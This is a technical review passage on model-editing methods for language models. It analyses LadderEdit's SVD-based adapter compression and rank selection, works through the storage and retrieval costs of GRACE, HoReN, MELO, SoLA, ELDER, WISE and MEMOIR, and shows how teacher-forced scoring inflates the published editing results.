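Each $v_j$ is a direction in the input space, and each $u_j$ is a direction in the output space. For an input vector $x$, term $j$ takes the component of $x$ along $v_j$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_j$, and adds that multiple of $u_j$ to the output. The $v_j$ are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the $u_j$.

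Keeping only the first $k$ terms gives a correction of rank $k$. As Li and Voigt explain in *LoRA on a Budget* (2026), no other matrix of that rank is closer to the original, measured by the squared differences between entries. Each term's squared singular value, called its energy, measures its share of the correction. If a correction had singular values 3, 2 and 1, their squares would be 9, 4 and 1, so the first term would hold 64% of the energy and the first two together would hold 93%.

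An adapter's size is proportional to its rank, so a rank-1 version needs an eighth of the space of a rank-8 adapter. Compression can also take little computation. Pulici and colleagues split $B$ and $A$ each into a thin matrix with perpendicular columns and an 8-by-8 matrix, then decompose only the product of the two small matrices.

Energy is a poor guide to how far an adapter can be compressed. Li and Voigt compressed 12 adapters, trained for tasks such as mathematical problems and database queries, to about a fifth of their total rank. When they kept the same share of energy in every matrix, one adapter performed worse than the original model. When they divided the same total rank according to measured changes in the models' outputs, every adapter kept at least 88% of its improvement. LadderEdit uses energy only to propose a rank, then tests how the compressed adapter behaves.

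### Finding the lowest rank that works

LadderEdit first trains the full adapter and tests it on a few prompts, which give scores $R$, $G$ and $L$ for reliability, generalization and locality. Each score has a minimum, $t_R$, $t_G$ or $t_L$. The margin $\mu$ is the smallest amount by which the full adapter clears these minimums:

$$\mu = \min\{R - t_R,\; G - t_G,\; L - t_L\}$$

Let $T(r)$ be the share of energy that a rank-$r$ version leaves out. The rank-selection score is

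$$S(r) = \frac{T(r)}{\max(\mu, 0) + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A low score means that compression removes little relative to the adapter's margin. LadderEdit proposes the lowest rank with a score below a threshold $\tau$.

It then tests the adapter at that rank and adds up any shortfalls. Writing $[z]_+$ for $z$ when it is positive and 0 otherwise, the total is

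$$H = 1.0\,[t_R - R]_+ + 0.8\,[t_G - G]_+ + 1.2\,[t_L - L]_+$$

If $H$ is zero, the adapter passes. If not, LadderEdit raises the rank by one and tests again, up to rank 8.

In one zsRE edit, the question is "What sports team was Stanislav Romanov a member of?" and the full adapter produces the target answer, Spartak Myjava. Yu and colleagues don't report the singular values for this edit, but on zsRE a rank-1 version keeps 55% of the energy on average and a rank-2 version keeps 75%. With those averages and an invented margin of 0.2, the scores are about $0.45/0.2 = 2.25$ at rank 1 and $0.25/0.2 = 1.25$ at rank 2. If the threshold were 3, LadderEdit would propose rank 1.

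At rank 1, the model answers "FC Spartak Mytishchi". Only the first half of the name is right, so the adapter fails. LadderEdit adds the second term, and the model answers "FC Spartak Myjava" again. The adapter passes, and LadderEdit stores it at rank 2, which takes about 2.5 megabytes instead of 10.

After a pass, LadderEdit tries one rank lower if the lower-rank version retains more than 92% of the energy. This affects 3.1% of edits. If an operator sets a storage limit, LadderEdit also shrinks the adapters that benefit least from their extra parameters.

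The published threshold doesn't fit this description. Yu and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.05, but the margin can't exceed 1, so an average edit scores at least 0.45 at rank 1 and LadderEdit would never propose that rank. Elsewhere they call the same value an audit threshold, so it may instead be the largest shortfall $H$ that still counts as a pass. That would also explain why they found that the weight on locality affects the results, since the weights would make no difference if a pass required $H$ to be exactly zero.

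### Most edits pass at rank 1

Yu and colleagues classified 2,000 edits from each of two test sets:

| Share of edits | zsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| Pass at rank 1 | 81.2% | 76.4% |
| Need rank 2 or higher | 13.4% | 16.8% |
| Need the full rank of 8 | 3.1% | 4.7% |
| Pass at rank 1 but fail at full rank | 4.3% | 6.7% |

The categories overlap, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

In another experiment, with 512 edits, the pass rates at rank 1 were lower, at 55% on zsRE and 65% on CounterFact. Rank 4 raised them only to 58% and 71%, so most of the failing adapters probably had not learned their edit well enough before compression. Only about 17 zsRE edits and 39 CounterFact edits passed at full rank but failed at rank 1. This supports the claim that compression harms few edits, but the share that pass at rank 1 remains uncertain.

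Some adapters improve when compressed. Yu and colleagues suggest that the weaker terms of the SVD can overfit to the wording of the edited question and so disturb the answers to other questions with similar words. Among the edits that passed only when compressed, locality improved more when the unrelated questions shared more words with the edited one. The correlations were moderate (0.38 on zsRE and 0.41 on CounterFact), and Yu and colleagues caution that they don't establish a cause.

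The paper's example is also weak. An edit gives Karim-Mohamed Maamoun's occupation as architect, but the full adapter produces "archaeologist". The compressed versions mention both occupations, which counts as a success because the answer contains the target. Chance may explain other cases, since each edit has only two or three test prompts and a single changed answer can turn a failure into a pass.

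As written, the selection rule would also miss these edits. When the full adapter fails, its margin is zero or negative, so the denominator of $S(r)$ shrinks to $\epsilon$. Every rank below 8 then gets a very high score, and LadderEdit proposes rank 8 without ever testing a smaller version. But Yu and colleagues report storing the architect edit in compressed form and only 0.1% of their adapters at rank 8, so their implementation must treat failing adapters differently.

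### Keeping every edit at low rank or some edits whole

With limited storage, an operator could keep some adapters uncompressed and delete the rest. Yu and colleagues compared this with compressing the adapters, using 512 edits and a combined score for the three kinds of test. Storage is measured relative to keeping every adapter uncompressed.

| Policy | Storage | Score on CounterFact | Score on zsRE |
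|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 91 adapters whole, drop 421 | 18% | 0.434 | 0.420 |
| Keep every adapter at rank 1 | 12–13% | 0.753 | 0.765 |
| Mix ranks without testing each edit | 18% | 0.815 | 0.796 |
| LadderEdit | 18% | 0.862 | 0.866 |

The poor result for dropping adapters is expected, because the original model has to handle 82% of the edits. Even the score of 0.42 may overstate how many corrections survive, because dropped edits still have perfect locality. If locality counts for a third of the score, they could contribute more than half of the 0.42. Yu and colleagues give three different descriptions of how they chose the 91 adapters, but no sensible choice could make up for the missing ones.

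LadderEdit is more usefully compared with the fixed mixture of ranks, which uses the same storage. LadderEdit leads by 0.05 on CounterFact and 0.07 on zsRE. These figures come from a single run, and the scoring may favour LadderEdit, because in related experiments Yu and colleagues calculate this score on the same prompts they used to choose the ranks. In another experiment, they deliberately chose ranks on the final test questions, and LadderEdit's average rose from 0.95 to 0.99. An effect of that size could account for much of the lead.

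Small differences are also hard to interpret in a longer test on 2,000 zsRE edits to LLaMA-3-8B. LadderEdit averaged 0.95 and used less storage than keeping every adapter at rank 2, which averaged 0.89. But Yu and colleagues also report 0.94 and 0.91 for LadderEdit with the same model, test set and number of edits. The gap is larger on the hardest tenth of edits, where LadderEdit scored 0.74 and keeping every adapter at rank 8 scored 0.62.

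### The compressed edits still outweigh the model

Full adapters for 10,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B take up 100.93 gigabytes. LadderEdit compresses them to 19.44 gigabytes, a 5.19-fold reduction that corresponds to an average rank of about 1.5. The model itself needs about 16 gigabytes in 16-bit form, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3*, so the full adapters are more than six times as large as the model, and the compressed ones are still about 20% larger than it.

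Compression slows the growth in storage but doesn't stop it. Each additional edit takes about 1.9 megabytes instead of 10.1, so the edits take more storage than the model after roughly 8,200 of them instead of 1,600. Even if every edit passed at rank 1, each would take 1.26 megabytes, and 10,000 would need 12.6 gigabytes.

This minimum also rules out one of the published results. Yu and colleagues report that the saving grows with the number of edits, from a factor of 2 at 100 edits to about 12 at 50,000. But a method that keeps at least one of eight ranks can't reduce storage by more than a factor of 8. At 50,000 edits, the rank-1 versions alone would need 63 gigabytes, while a twelvefold saving would leave only 42 gigabytes.

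Storing each parameter in fewer bits would reduce the total further. With 8-bit numbers, LadderEdit's average score fell by only 0.01. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the storage, so the combined saving should be about a factor of 10, rather than the 20 that Yu and colleagues give. That would bring 10,000 edits down to just under 10 gigabytes.

LadderEdit doesn't reduce the computation needed for training, because it has to train each adapter in full before compressing it. Compression and testing raise the time to insert an edit from 86 to 124 milliseconds, which adds about six minutes over 10,000 edits. Both times are so short that they probably leave out most of the training. ELDER took about two seconds per edit on a model of similar size. LadderEdit also raises peak memory on the graphics processor from 18.4 to 18.8 gigabytes.

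A second set of timings conflicts with the first on which method is faster. In this set, inserting a full adapter takes longer as adapters accumulate, reaching 850 milliseconds at 50,000 edits, compared with 150 for LadderEdit. LadderEdit overtakes it after about 2,000 edits, so it should already be the faster method at 10,000. Yu and colleagues don't reconcile the two results.

With its rank-selection score, LadderEdit tests an average of 1.21 compressed adapters per edit, compared with 1.85 when starting at rank 1 and moving up, and 8 when trying every rank. Starting at rank 1 scored 0.89, while trying every rank and storing the lowest that passes scored 0.93. Both rules should choose the same rank for any edit that passes at some rank, so the difference probably reflects noise or some unreported detail. LadderEdit scored 0.91, between the two, so these results show that its rank-selection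 score saves tests but not that it improves the stored adapters.

Unlike GRACE, LadderEdit also needs someone to supply rephrasings and unrelated questions for each edit. If these test prompts miss a problem, the operator can't restore the discarded terms without training the adapter again. For safety-critical uses, Yu and colleagues recommend checking the compressed versions periodically against the full adapters, but an operator who keeps the full adapters saves no storage.

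### Every test question gets the right adapter

LadderEdit stores edits but has no method of its own for finding them. In the main experiments, Yu and colleagues give each test question the adapter of the edit it belongs to, so a rephrased question can't miss its edit. Such misses are the failure that limits GRACE most. Yu and colleagues also assign adapters to unrelated questions, so the experiments don't test deferral either.

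Retrieving the wrong adapter can lose the correction completely. Pulici and colleagues tested their film adapters on questions about 30 films. The model answered 30% of the questions correctly with the right adapter and 1.7% with another film's adapter, even when that film was the most similar one available. It also scored 1.7% with no adapter. Two films by the same director usually have different casts and release years, so an adapter for one seldom helps with the other.

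With perfect lookup, an edit's score also shouldn't depend on how many other edits the memory holds, since the adapters are separate and frozen. Yet on Mistral-7B, reliability with full adapters fell from 1.00 after 100 zsRE edits to 0.81 after 2,000, and LadderEdit's fell by the same amount. Forgetting can't explain the drop, because training a new adapter doesn't change the earlier ones. The later edits may have been harder to learn, but that wouldn't explain why LadderEdit scored 0.92 on rephrasings, well above its score on the wording used in training.

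In the longest test, which applied 50,000 WikiBigEdit edits to Qwen2.5-7B, LadderEdit had a reliability of 0.75, a generalization of 0.84 and a locality of 0.98. These figures measure how the stored adapters perform once the system has found the right one, so they don't measure how often it would find the right one among 50,000.

An appendix to *LadderEdit* includes a smaller test with realistic retrieval, on 1,000 zsRE edits to LLaMA-3-8B. A separate language model turns each question into a vector, and the system selects a single adapter by similarity. For this separate model, Yu and colleagues tried Contriever and E5-large, which are retrievers trained for such searches, and MPNet, a general-purpose model that they did not train further.

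| How LadderEdit finds the adapter | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned in advance | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Contriever | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| E5-large | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| MPNet | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Full adapters also averaged 0.92 with Contriever, so compression doesn't seem to make retrieval errors worse. The losses are modest, and generalization scores of 0.81 to 0.86 are far better than GRACE's typical results on models of this size.

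The drop in reliability is puzzling, however, because a search over the stored questions should always find the adapter for a question that is repeated exactly. The index may instead contain something else, such as a description of each edit.

This is also an easy retrieval test, because zsRE questions usually name different subjects and the memory holds only 1,000 edits. Yu and colleagues did not test LadderEdit with a retriever on WikiBigEdit, where HoReN often confused related facts.

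## Storage and search costs on one scale

Published storage figures for the same method can differ widely. The MELO paper (Yu and colleagues) reports 0.12 million parameters for 1,000 edits, or about 250 bytes per edit at two bytes per parameter. The LadderEdit paper (Yu and colleagues) reports 100.93 gigabytes for 10,000 edits with MELO, or about 10 megabytes per edit, roughly 40,000 times as much. The MELO figure comes from a model with 60 million parameters and one small trained block for every 100 edits, whereas the LadderEdit figure comes from a model with eight billion parameters and a separate rank-8 adapter for each edit. Neither figure includes MELO's keys.

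A fair comparison puts every method on the same model and counts everything an operator has to keep after editing.

### Assumptions and formulas

The calculations below use the dimensions of LLaMA-3-8B. Its hidden states have $h = 4{,}096$ numbers, and the vectors inside its feed-forward blocks have $m = 14{,}336$. All the methods except LadderEdit attach to the second matrix of one or more feed-forward blocks. This matrix turns $m$ numbers into $h$, so a rank-1 adapter on it has $s = h + m = 18{,}432$ parameters.

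The other assumptions are:

- The $N$ edits correct $N$ separate facts with different answers, so no two edits can share an entry.
- Each number takes two bytes, and each position in a mask or allocation code takes one bit.
- Keys in GRACE and HoReN have 14,336 numbers, because both methods read the vector that enters the matrix. Keys in MELO and SoLA are hidden states with 4,096 numbers.
- MELO uses its settings for questions: rank 2, four matrices and $b = 100$ edits per block. A second version gives each edit its own block.
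- SoLA has a rank-4 adapter on three matrices for each edit, as in its BERT experiments.
- ELDER has six layers with four rank-8 adapters each, and its routers read hidden states.
- LadderEdit keeps its measured average of 972,000 parameters per edit at every scale. A retriever adds a vector of 1,024 numbers per edit.

The totals exclude the answer text, which takes a few bytes per edit, and anything needed only during training. In the formulas, $C$ is the number of MELO's clusters, which here equals $N$.

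| Method | Values, adapters or side memory | Keys and other records |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | $hN$ | $(m+1)N$ |
| HoReN | $hN$ | $mN$ |
| MELO | $4 \cdot 2s \cdot N/b$ | $(h+1)N + (h+1)C$ |
| SoLA | $3 \cdot 4s \cdot N$ | $(h+1)N$ |
| LadderEdit | $972{,}000\,N$ | $1{,}024\,N$ |
| ELDER | $6 \cdot 4 \cdot 8s$ | $6 \cdot 4h$ for the routers, plus $24N$ bits |
| WISE | $hm$ | one threshold |
| MEMOIR | $hm$ | $2m$, plus $mN$ bits |

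MEMOIR's $2m$ covers its permutation and the average activation that it subtracts from each prompt. ELDER's codes stop growing at 140 kilobytes.

The next table gives the totals in parameters, counting every 16 bits as one parameter, and in bytes. M stands for million and B for billion.

| Method | 1,000 edits | 10,000 edits | 50,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELDER | 3.64M (7.3 MB) | 3.65M (7.3 MB) | 3.71M (7.4 MB) |
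| WISE | 58.7M (117 MB) | 58.7M (117 MB) | 58.7M (117 MB) |
| MEMOIR | 59.6M (119 MB) | 67.7M (135 MB) | 104M (207 MB) |
| MELO, 100 edits per block | 9.67M (19 MB) | 96.7M (193 MB) | 483M (967 MB) |
| GRACE or HoReN | 18.4M (37 MB) | 184M (369 MB) | 922M (1.84 GB) |
| MELO, one edit per block | 156M (311 MB) | 1.56B (3.11 GB) | 7.78B (15.6 GB) |
| SoLA | 225M (451 MB) | 2.25B (4.51 GB) | 11.3B (22.5 GB) |
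| LadderEdit | 973M (1.95 GB) | 9.73B (19.5 GB) | 48.7B (97.3 GB) |
| Uncompressed rank-8 adapters | 5.05B (10.1 GB) | 50.5B (101 GB) | 252B (505 GB) |

At 50,000 edits, LadderEdit needs about 13,000 times as much storage as ELDER. The model takes 16 GB, and HoReN's 50,000 entries add only about an eighth to that. One gigabyte holds roughly 27,000 edits in HoReN, 2,200 in SoLA and 500 in LadderEdit.

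Two of these figures can be checked against the table for 10,000 edits in Yu and colleagues' LadderEdit paper. The table lists MEMOIR at 0.14 GB, which matches the calculation here only if that figure includes its masks. It lists ELDER at 0.08 GB, eleven times the figure here, and the settings in ELDER's own paper don't explain the difference.

LadderEdit's row is the least certain because its paper leads to two different storage figures for 1,000 edits. The published distribution of ranks averages 1.31, which would take 1.65 GB, but a separate table gives 3.84 GB for the same model, test set and number of edits.

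### What to count

Papers on these methods use at least three measures of size. Some count what the editor trains at one time, some count everything it has trained by the end, and a few include the keys. At 10,000 edits, the three measures put the methods in very different orders:

| Method | Trained at one time | Trained in total | Everything stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE or HoReN | 0.004M | 41.0M | 184M |
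| MELO, 100 edits per block | 0.15M | 14.7M | 96.7M |
| SoLA | 0.22M | 2,212M | 2,253M |
| ELDER | 3.64M | 3.64M | 3.65M |
| LadderEdit | 5.05M | 9,720M | 9,730M |
| WISE | 11.7M | 58.7M | 58.7M |
| MEMOIR | 16.8M | 58.7M | 67.7M |

The first column helps estimate the memory needed for training, but it doesn't measure how much an operator has to store. SoLA has a low figure in that column but needs more than 600 times as much storage as ELDER in the last. WISE trains far more parameters at one time than HoReN, but its finished memory is less than a third the size of HoReN's.

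Keys take up the largest share of storage when the corrections are small. Keys make up 78% of a HoReN entry but only 2% of what SoLA stores for an edit. With 100 edits per block, MELO's keys and cluster records take up 85% of its storage.

MELO's comparison with GRACE shows how easily such choices reverse a result. Yu and colleagues count 1,000 vectors of 512 numbers for GRACE, or 0.51 million parameters, about four times MELO's 0.12 million. But Hartvigsen and colleagues needed only 137 GRACE entries for 1,000 questions, or 0.21 million numbers including keys, while MELO's total with keys is at least 0.63 million. If answers recurred equally often in the two tests, MELO stores about three times as many numbers as GRACE.

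Fang and colleagues also leave out keys, and attribute this to GRACE's convention. Hartvigsen and colleagues report trainable parameters separately, but their formula for the memory of an edit includes the key. Fang and colleagues add that keys "would roughly double" the figure for GRACE and HoReN, which would be true if a key were as long as a value. But in their experiments the codebook is attached to the same matrix that WISE copies, and WISE's 58.72 million parameters equal $4{,}096 \times 14{,}336$. The vectors entering that matrix have 14,336 numbers and those leaving it have 4,096, so including keys should multiply the total by 4.5.

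### When a fixed memory becomes smaller

Fang and colleagues estimate that HoReN outgrows WISE at about 14,000 to 15,000 edits. The estimate follows from counting values alone. WISE's matrix has $m$ columns of $h$ numbers each, and a HoReN value also has $h$ numbers, so the two memories are equal at

$$N = \frac{hm}{h} = m = 14{,}336$$

With keys, the crossover comes much earlier:

$$N = \frac{hm}{h + m} = \frac{58{,}720{,}256}{18{,}432} \approx 3{,}200$$

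If keys had only 4,096 numbers, as the remark about doubling implies, the crossover would be about 7,200 edits. On SEA-LION, whose corresponding matrix connects vectors of 25,600 and 5,120 numbers, including the keys lowers the crossover from 25,600 edits to about 4,300.

Full adapters reach the size of WISE's memory after far fewer edits, about 260 in SoLA and 60 in LadderEdit. ELDER's pool is smaller, about the size of 200 HoReN entries.

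WISE's memory might have grown in Fang and colleagues' longer tests, because their settings merge its shards every 1,000 edits and leave retrieval on. If these settings kept a separate side memory for each 1,000 edits, as in WISE-Retrieve, WISE would gain 58.7 million parameters each time. That is more than three times HoReN's growth rate counting its keys, and HoReN would always be smaller.

Even if WISE's memory stays fixed in size, the earlier crossover is a weak reason to choose WISE. At 5,000 edits, Fang and colleagues measured a generalization of 0.92 for HoReN and 0.37 for WISE. HoReN then needs about 67 MB more storage, which is less than half a percent of the model's size. Storage matters much only when the methods work about equally well or the memory must fit on a small device.

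MEMOIR is a stronger competitor on storage. It starts with a matrix as large as WISE's, and each edit adds only a mask that takes as much space as 896 numbers, about a twentieth of a HoReN entry. After about 3,350 edits, HoReN takes more storage than MEMOIR.

Weight editors add no side memory, but an operator who may want to undo the edits has to keep the original weights. AlphaEdit changes five matrices in LLaMA-3.1-8B, which have 293.6 million parameters in total. A backup of these matrices takes 587 MB, as much as about 16,000 HoReN entries with their keys.

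### Searching 50,000 keys

For each question, GRACE compares one vector with every key. With 50,000 keys of 14,336 numbers, this takes

$$50{,}000 \times 14{,}336 \approx 0.72 \text{ billion}$$

multiplications. A forward pass through an eight-billion-parameter model takes about eight billion for each token, so a question with 20 tokens takes about 160 billion. The search adds less than half a percent.

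HoReN goes through its keys three times, once to weight them, once to average them and once to compare them with the refined query. In total, the search takes 2.15 billion multiplications, or 1.3% of the computation needed to process the question. This share falls as the model generates its answer, because the search happens only once.

WISE has no keys, but its routing score takes another 58.7 million multiplications per token. For a 20-token question, that comes to 1.17 billion, more than GRACE needs to search 50,000 keys.

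When a graphics processor handles one question at a time, it often spends longer fetching numbers from its memory than calculating with them, so search time depends on more than the number of multiplications. The 50,000 keys take up 1.43 GB, compared with 16 GB for the model. At 1.5 terabytes per second, a plausible speed for a data-centre card, reading the keys once takes about 1 millisecond and reading the model takes about 11. HoReN's three passes over the keys would take about 3 milliseconds per question.

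In Fang and colleagues' tests, GRACE took 100 milliseconds per query with only 1,000 edits, far longer than the search alone would take. HoReN searches its keys three times as often but was no slower, so the delay probably comes from other parts of the codebook's implementation.

Exact search would become a burden with hundreds of thousands of edits. At about 560,000 edits, the keys alone would be as large as the model. An approximate index, which searches only the part of the memory likely to contain a match, would then be worth using even though it would occasionally miss a key.

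MELO's two-stage search checks fewer keys, unless every fact has its own cluster. ELDER and MEMOIR instead compress what they compare. For 50,000 edits, ELDER searches at most 140 kilobytes of codes and MEMOIR searches 90 megabytes of masks. LadderEdit's retrieval vectors take 102 megabytes, but the operator also has to store and run the retriever. A retriever the size of BERT would add 110 million parameters, nearly twice as many as WISE's side memory.

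### Loading the adapter

After the search, the system has to fetch the correction. A HoReN value takes 8 kilobytes, while an adapter takes 442 kilobytes in SoLA and 1.9 megabytes on average in LadderEdit. If the adapters are already on the graphics processor, reading one takes almost no time compared with reading the model.

Large adapter collections don't fit in the graphics processor's memory. In LadderEdit's test with 10,000 edits, the model and the compressed adapters together need about 35 GB, but Yu and colleagues report a peak of only 18.8 GB on the processor during insertion, so most of the adapters must have been stored elsewhere. Their timings cover only the insertion of edits, so they don't show how long it takes to load an adapter back into that memory to answer a question.

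If the connection from the computer's main memory carries 25 GB per second, a compressed adapter loads in roughly 0.08 milliseconds and an uncompressed one in roughly 0.4 milliseconds. A user asking a single question would not notice either delay.

When a busy server handles 64 questions at once and each needs a different adapter, loading takes about 5 milliseconds for compressed adapters and 26 for uncompressed ones, longer than reading the entire model. Search time grows much less with the number of questions, because the processor can read each key once and compare it with all 64. Loading is therefore likely to be the bottleneck for large adapters on a busy server, and compression helps even if disk space is cheap.

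### Five ways to limit growth

**Merging repeated edits** helps when people keep reporting the same error in different words. GRACE averaged 7.3 edits per key on such a stream. At that ratio, 50,000 edits to the eight-billion-parameter model would need about 6,850 entries and 126 million parameters instead of 922 million. But a later conflict can disable some of the merged edits, and an operator can't withdraw a merged edit on its own. Merging does almost nothing for a stream of unrelated facts.

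**Batching edits into one adapter**, as MELO does, works for unrelated facts if the corrections can wait. It divides the size of the adapters by the number of edits in a batch but leaves the keys as they are. On the eight-billion-parameter model, the storage per edit is

$$\frac{147{,}456}{b} + 8{,}194$$

parameters. The two terms are equal at a batch size of 18. Going from single edits to batches of 100 therefore saves a factor of 16 rather than 100, and batches of 1,000 would save only another 14%. Larger batches may also need larger blocks. When Yu and colleagues trained blocks of different ranks on 100 edits each, higher ranks usually gave better reliability and generalization, especially in the smaller of two T5 models. Single edits also become hard to withdraw.

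**Sharing a pool or side memory** stops nearly all storage growth, but edits can interfere with each other. At 50,000 edits, ELDER would have about 73 parameters per edit and WISE about 1,200, compared with 4,096 in a single GRACE value. Sharing suits a limited number of short corrections, especially if the operator can estimate that number in advance and test the memory at that size. It is a poor choice when individual edits may have to be withdrawn, although MEMOIR's masks make withdrawal easier than it is in WISE. For very tight storage limits, the LadderEdit paper recommends MEMOIR, which needs less than a hundredth of LadderEdit's space at 10,000 edits. In the paper's WikiBigEdit test with that many edits, MEMOIR averaged 0.77 and LadderEdit 0.88.

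**Deleting edits to stay within a fixed budget** caps the memory's size but loses some corrections completely. In the LadderEdit test, with room for 91 of 512 adapters, deleting the oldest edits first scored 0.20 and deleting the least recently used scored 0.22. A small network that predicted which edits would be useful reached 0.35, or 0.41 when the original model answered the other questions. The remaining adapters still scored 0.93 to 0.94, so nearly all of the loss came from the missing ones. Deletion makes sense when corrections expire, such as the name of a current office-holder, or when most questions concern a small share of the edits. It is dangerous for rare but important errors, because a usage-based rule would delete those corrections first.

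**Storing each correction in less detail** keeps every edit and works for any stream of simple facts, but storage still grows with each edit. One way is to lower the adapter's rank, as LadderEdit does, but the number of matrices adapted matters just as much. Each unit of rank in a LadderEdit adapter takes about 631,000 parameters, as many as rank-1 adapters on 34 of the feed-forward matrices considered here. SoLA's rank-4 adapters on three matrices have about a third as many parameters as a LadderEdit adapter at rank 1. Adapting fewer matrices might therefore save more storage than compression, if the edits still work.

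A codebook's keys are the obvious part to compress. Storing HoReN's keys in 8 bits would shrink an entry by 39%, while doing the same to its values would save only 11%. MEMOIR goes further, reducing a vector of the same length to one bit per position, and still recognizes most rephrasings. With keys that small, a HoReN entry would take the space of about 5,000 numbers, and HoReN would need nearly 12,000 edits to take up as much storage as WISE. It is an open question whether HoReN's comparison of directions would work with such coarse keys.

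## How far the published comparisons agree

Anyone can work out the size of a memory from a method's settings. How well it works is a matter for experiments, and the experiments often disagree. GRACE appears in most of the comparisons, so it is the easiest method to follow from paper to paper. MELO's developers reported that GRACE answered 94% of rephrased zsRE questions correctly. Later papers put the figure between 0% and 37%, as these results after 1,000 edits show:

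| GRACE as tested in the paper on | Model | Reliability | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELDER | GPT2-XL | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| ELDER | LLaMA2-7B | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| WISE | LLaMA2-7B | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| HoReN | LLaMA-3-8B | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| HoReN | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| LadderEdit | LLaMA-3-8B | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| LadderEdit | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| LadderEdit | Mistral-7B | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The choice of model explains most of the difference between 0.94 and the other results. MELO's developers tested zsRE on T5, and Rizwan and colleagues also found that GRACE handled rephrasings well on T5 but not on Llama-2-7B. The stream that GRACE and MELO share also has five wordings per question, so a new wording has several stored neighbours it might match. The 0.94 result therefore can't be generalised to larger models or to streams with one wording per question.

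The remaining gap is between GRACE's scores of 0.02 and 0.37 on rephrasings, which two teams measured on LLaMA-3-8B with the same number of edits. Fang and colleagues started GRACE with a radius of 1, and Yu and colleagues, in the LadderEdit paper, don't report theirs. A better radius is unlikely to explain the higher score, because *WISE* found that even an initial radius of 500 didn't help.

Differences in scoring are a more likely cause. In tests by Li and colleagues, the unedited LLaMA2-7B got 0.37% of rephrased questions right, and GRACE got 0.46%. In *WISE*, the unedited LLaMA2-7B scored 0.36 out of 1, about a hundred times as high. A memory that missed every rephrasing would score about the same as the unedited model, so roughly 0.00 in Li and colleagues' tests and 0.36 in *WISE*.

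### Supplying the correct words during the test

Many editing papers test models with teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes this as appending the correct answer to the question and running the model once, so that the model predicts each answer token from the question and the correct earlier tokens. In ordinary use, called free decoding, the model predicts each token from the question and the tokens it has already produced.

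If the target answer to question $x$ has tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$ and the model predicts $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_L$, a common score is the share of matching tokens:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_j = y_j]$$

The model chooses $\hat{y}_j$ given $x$ and the earlier tokens, which are $y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}$ with teacher forcing and $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_{j-1}$ with free decoding.

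Suppose the question is who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, the target is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and each name is one token. An unedited model wrongly begins with "Albert". Under free decoding, it continues with "Einstein" and scores 0. Under teacher forcing, the test replaces "Albert" with "Wilhelm", which makes "Conrad" and "Röntgen" easy to predict. The model then gets two of the three tokens right and scores 0.67, even though it would not have produced the target on its own.

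Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much this practice and three others inflate results. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering collections, and tested each model on the questions it had got wrong before editing. They applied six editors to three models with seven or eight billion parameters. With one edit at a time, average reliability was 0.96 in the usual editing test and 0.39 in a realistic one, where the prompt begins with an instruction, the model decodes freely and stops by itself, and a second language model judges whether the whole answer is right.

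They then changed the conditions one by one on Llama-3-8B, using 3,000 QAEdit questions. The table gives reliability after a single edit:

| Prompt | How the test obtains and scores the answer | Fine-tuning | ROME | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | Teacher forcing, matching tokens | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Question only | Free decoding to target length, matching tokens | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
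| Question only | Free decoding to target length, judged | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Question only | Free decoding, model stops by itself, judged | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| With instruction | Teacher forcing, matching tokens | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| With instruction | Free decoding to target length, matching tokens | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| With instruction | Free decoding to target length, judged | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
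| With instruction | Free decoding, model stops by itself, judged | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

Teacher forcing inflates a memory's score most when the memory fails to find the edit. When the prompt is the question alone, GRACE finds the edit, and teacher forcing makes no difference to its score. When an instruction precedes the question, GRACE mostly misses the edit, and teacher forcing raises its score from 0.04 to 0.41.

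This fits GRACE's two scores on rephrased prompts with LLaMA-3-8B. Fang and colleagues use free decoding and report 0.02, which is close to the score for a missed edit under that method. Yu and colleagues don't say which method they used, but the 0.37 in their LadderEdit paper is close to the score for a missed edit under teacher forcing. GRACE probably recognized almost no rephrasings in either test.

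Scoring differences can't explain the whole table, because the LadderEdit paper also reports only 0.02 for GRACE on Mistral-7B. There the score fell from 0.15 after 100 edits to 0.01 after 2,000, probably because many rephrasings retrieved another edit's vector, as in GRACE's similar fall in *WISE*. A missed rephrasing can get either the original answer or another edit's correction, depending on the radii and the arrangement of the model's hidden states, so the same method can score very differently even under one scoring rule.

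### Edited models that don't stop

For successful edits, teacher forcing is a smaller problem than the length of the answer. With only the question as the prompt, GRACE's reliability fell from 0.99 to 0.30 once the model had to end its answer by itself. One edited model answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", then repeated the name twice. Another answered a question about India's parliament with the right name, Mary Kom, but added irrelevant remarks about boxing. Under the judge's instructions, a repeated answer is incorrect. Many users would be less strict, but Yang and colleagues also found that edited models added false statements.

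HoReN's published scores come from conditions like those in the second row of the table. Fang and colleagues let the model decode freely, but they cut the output to the length of the target and give credit for each matching token. Their reliability of 0.99 therefore shows that the output starts with the right words, but the model may continue past them. HoReN might handle an added instruction better than GRACE because it averages over many of the question's tokens.

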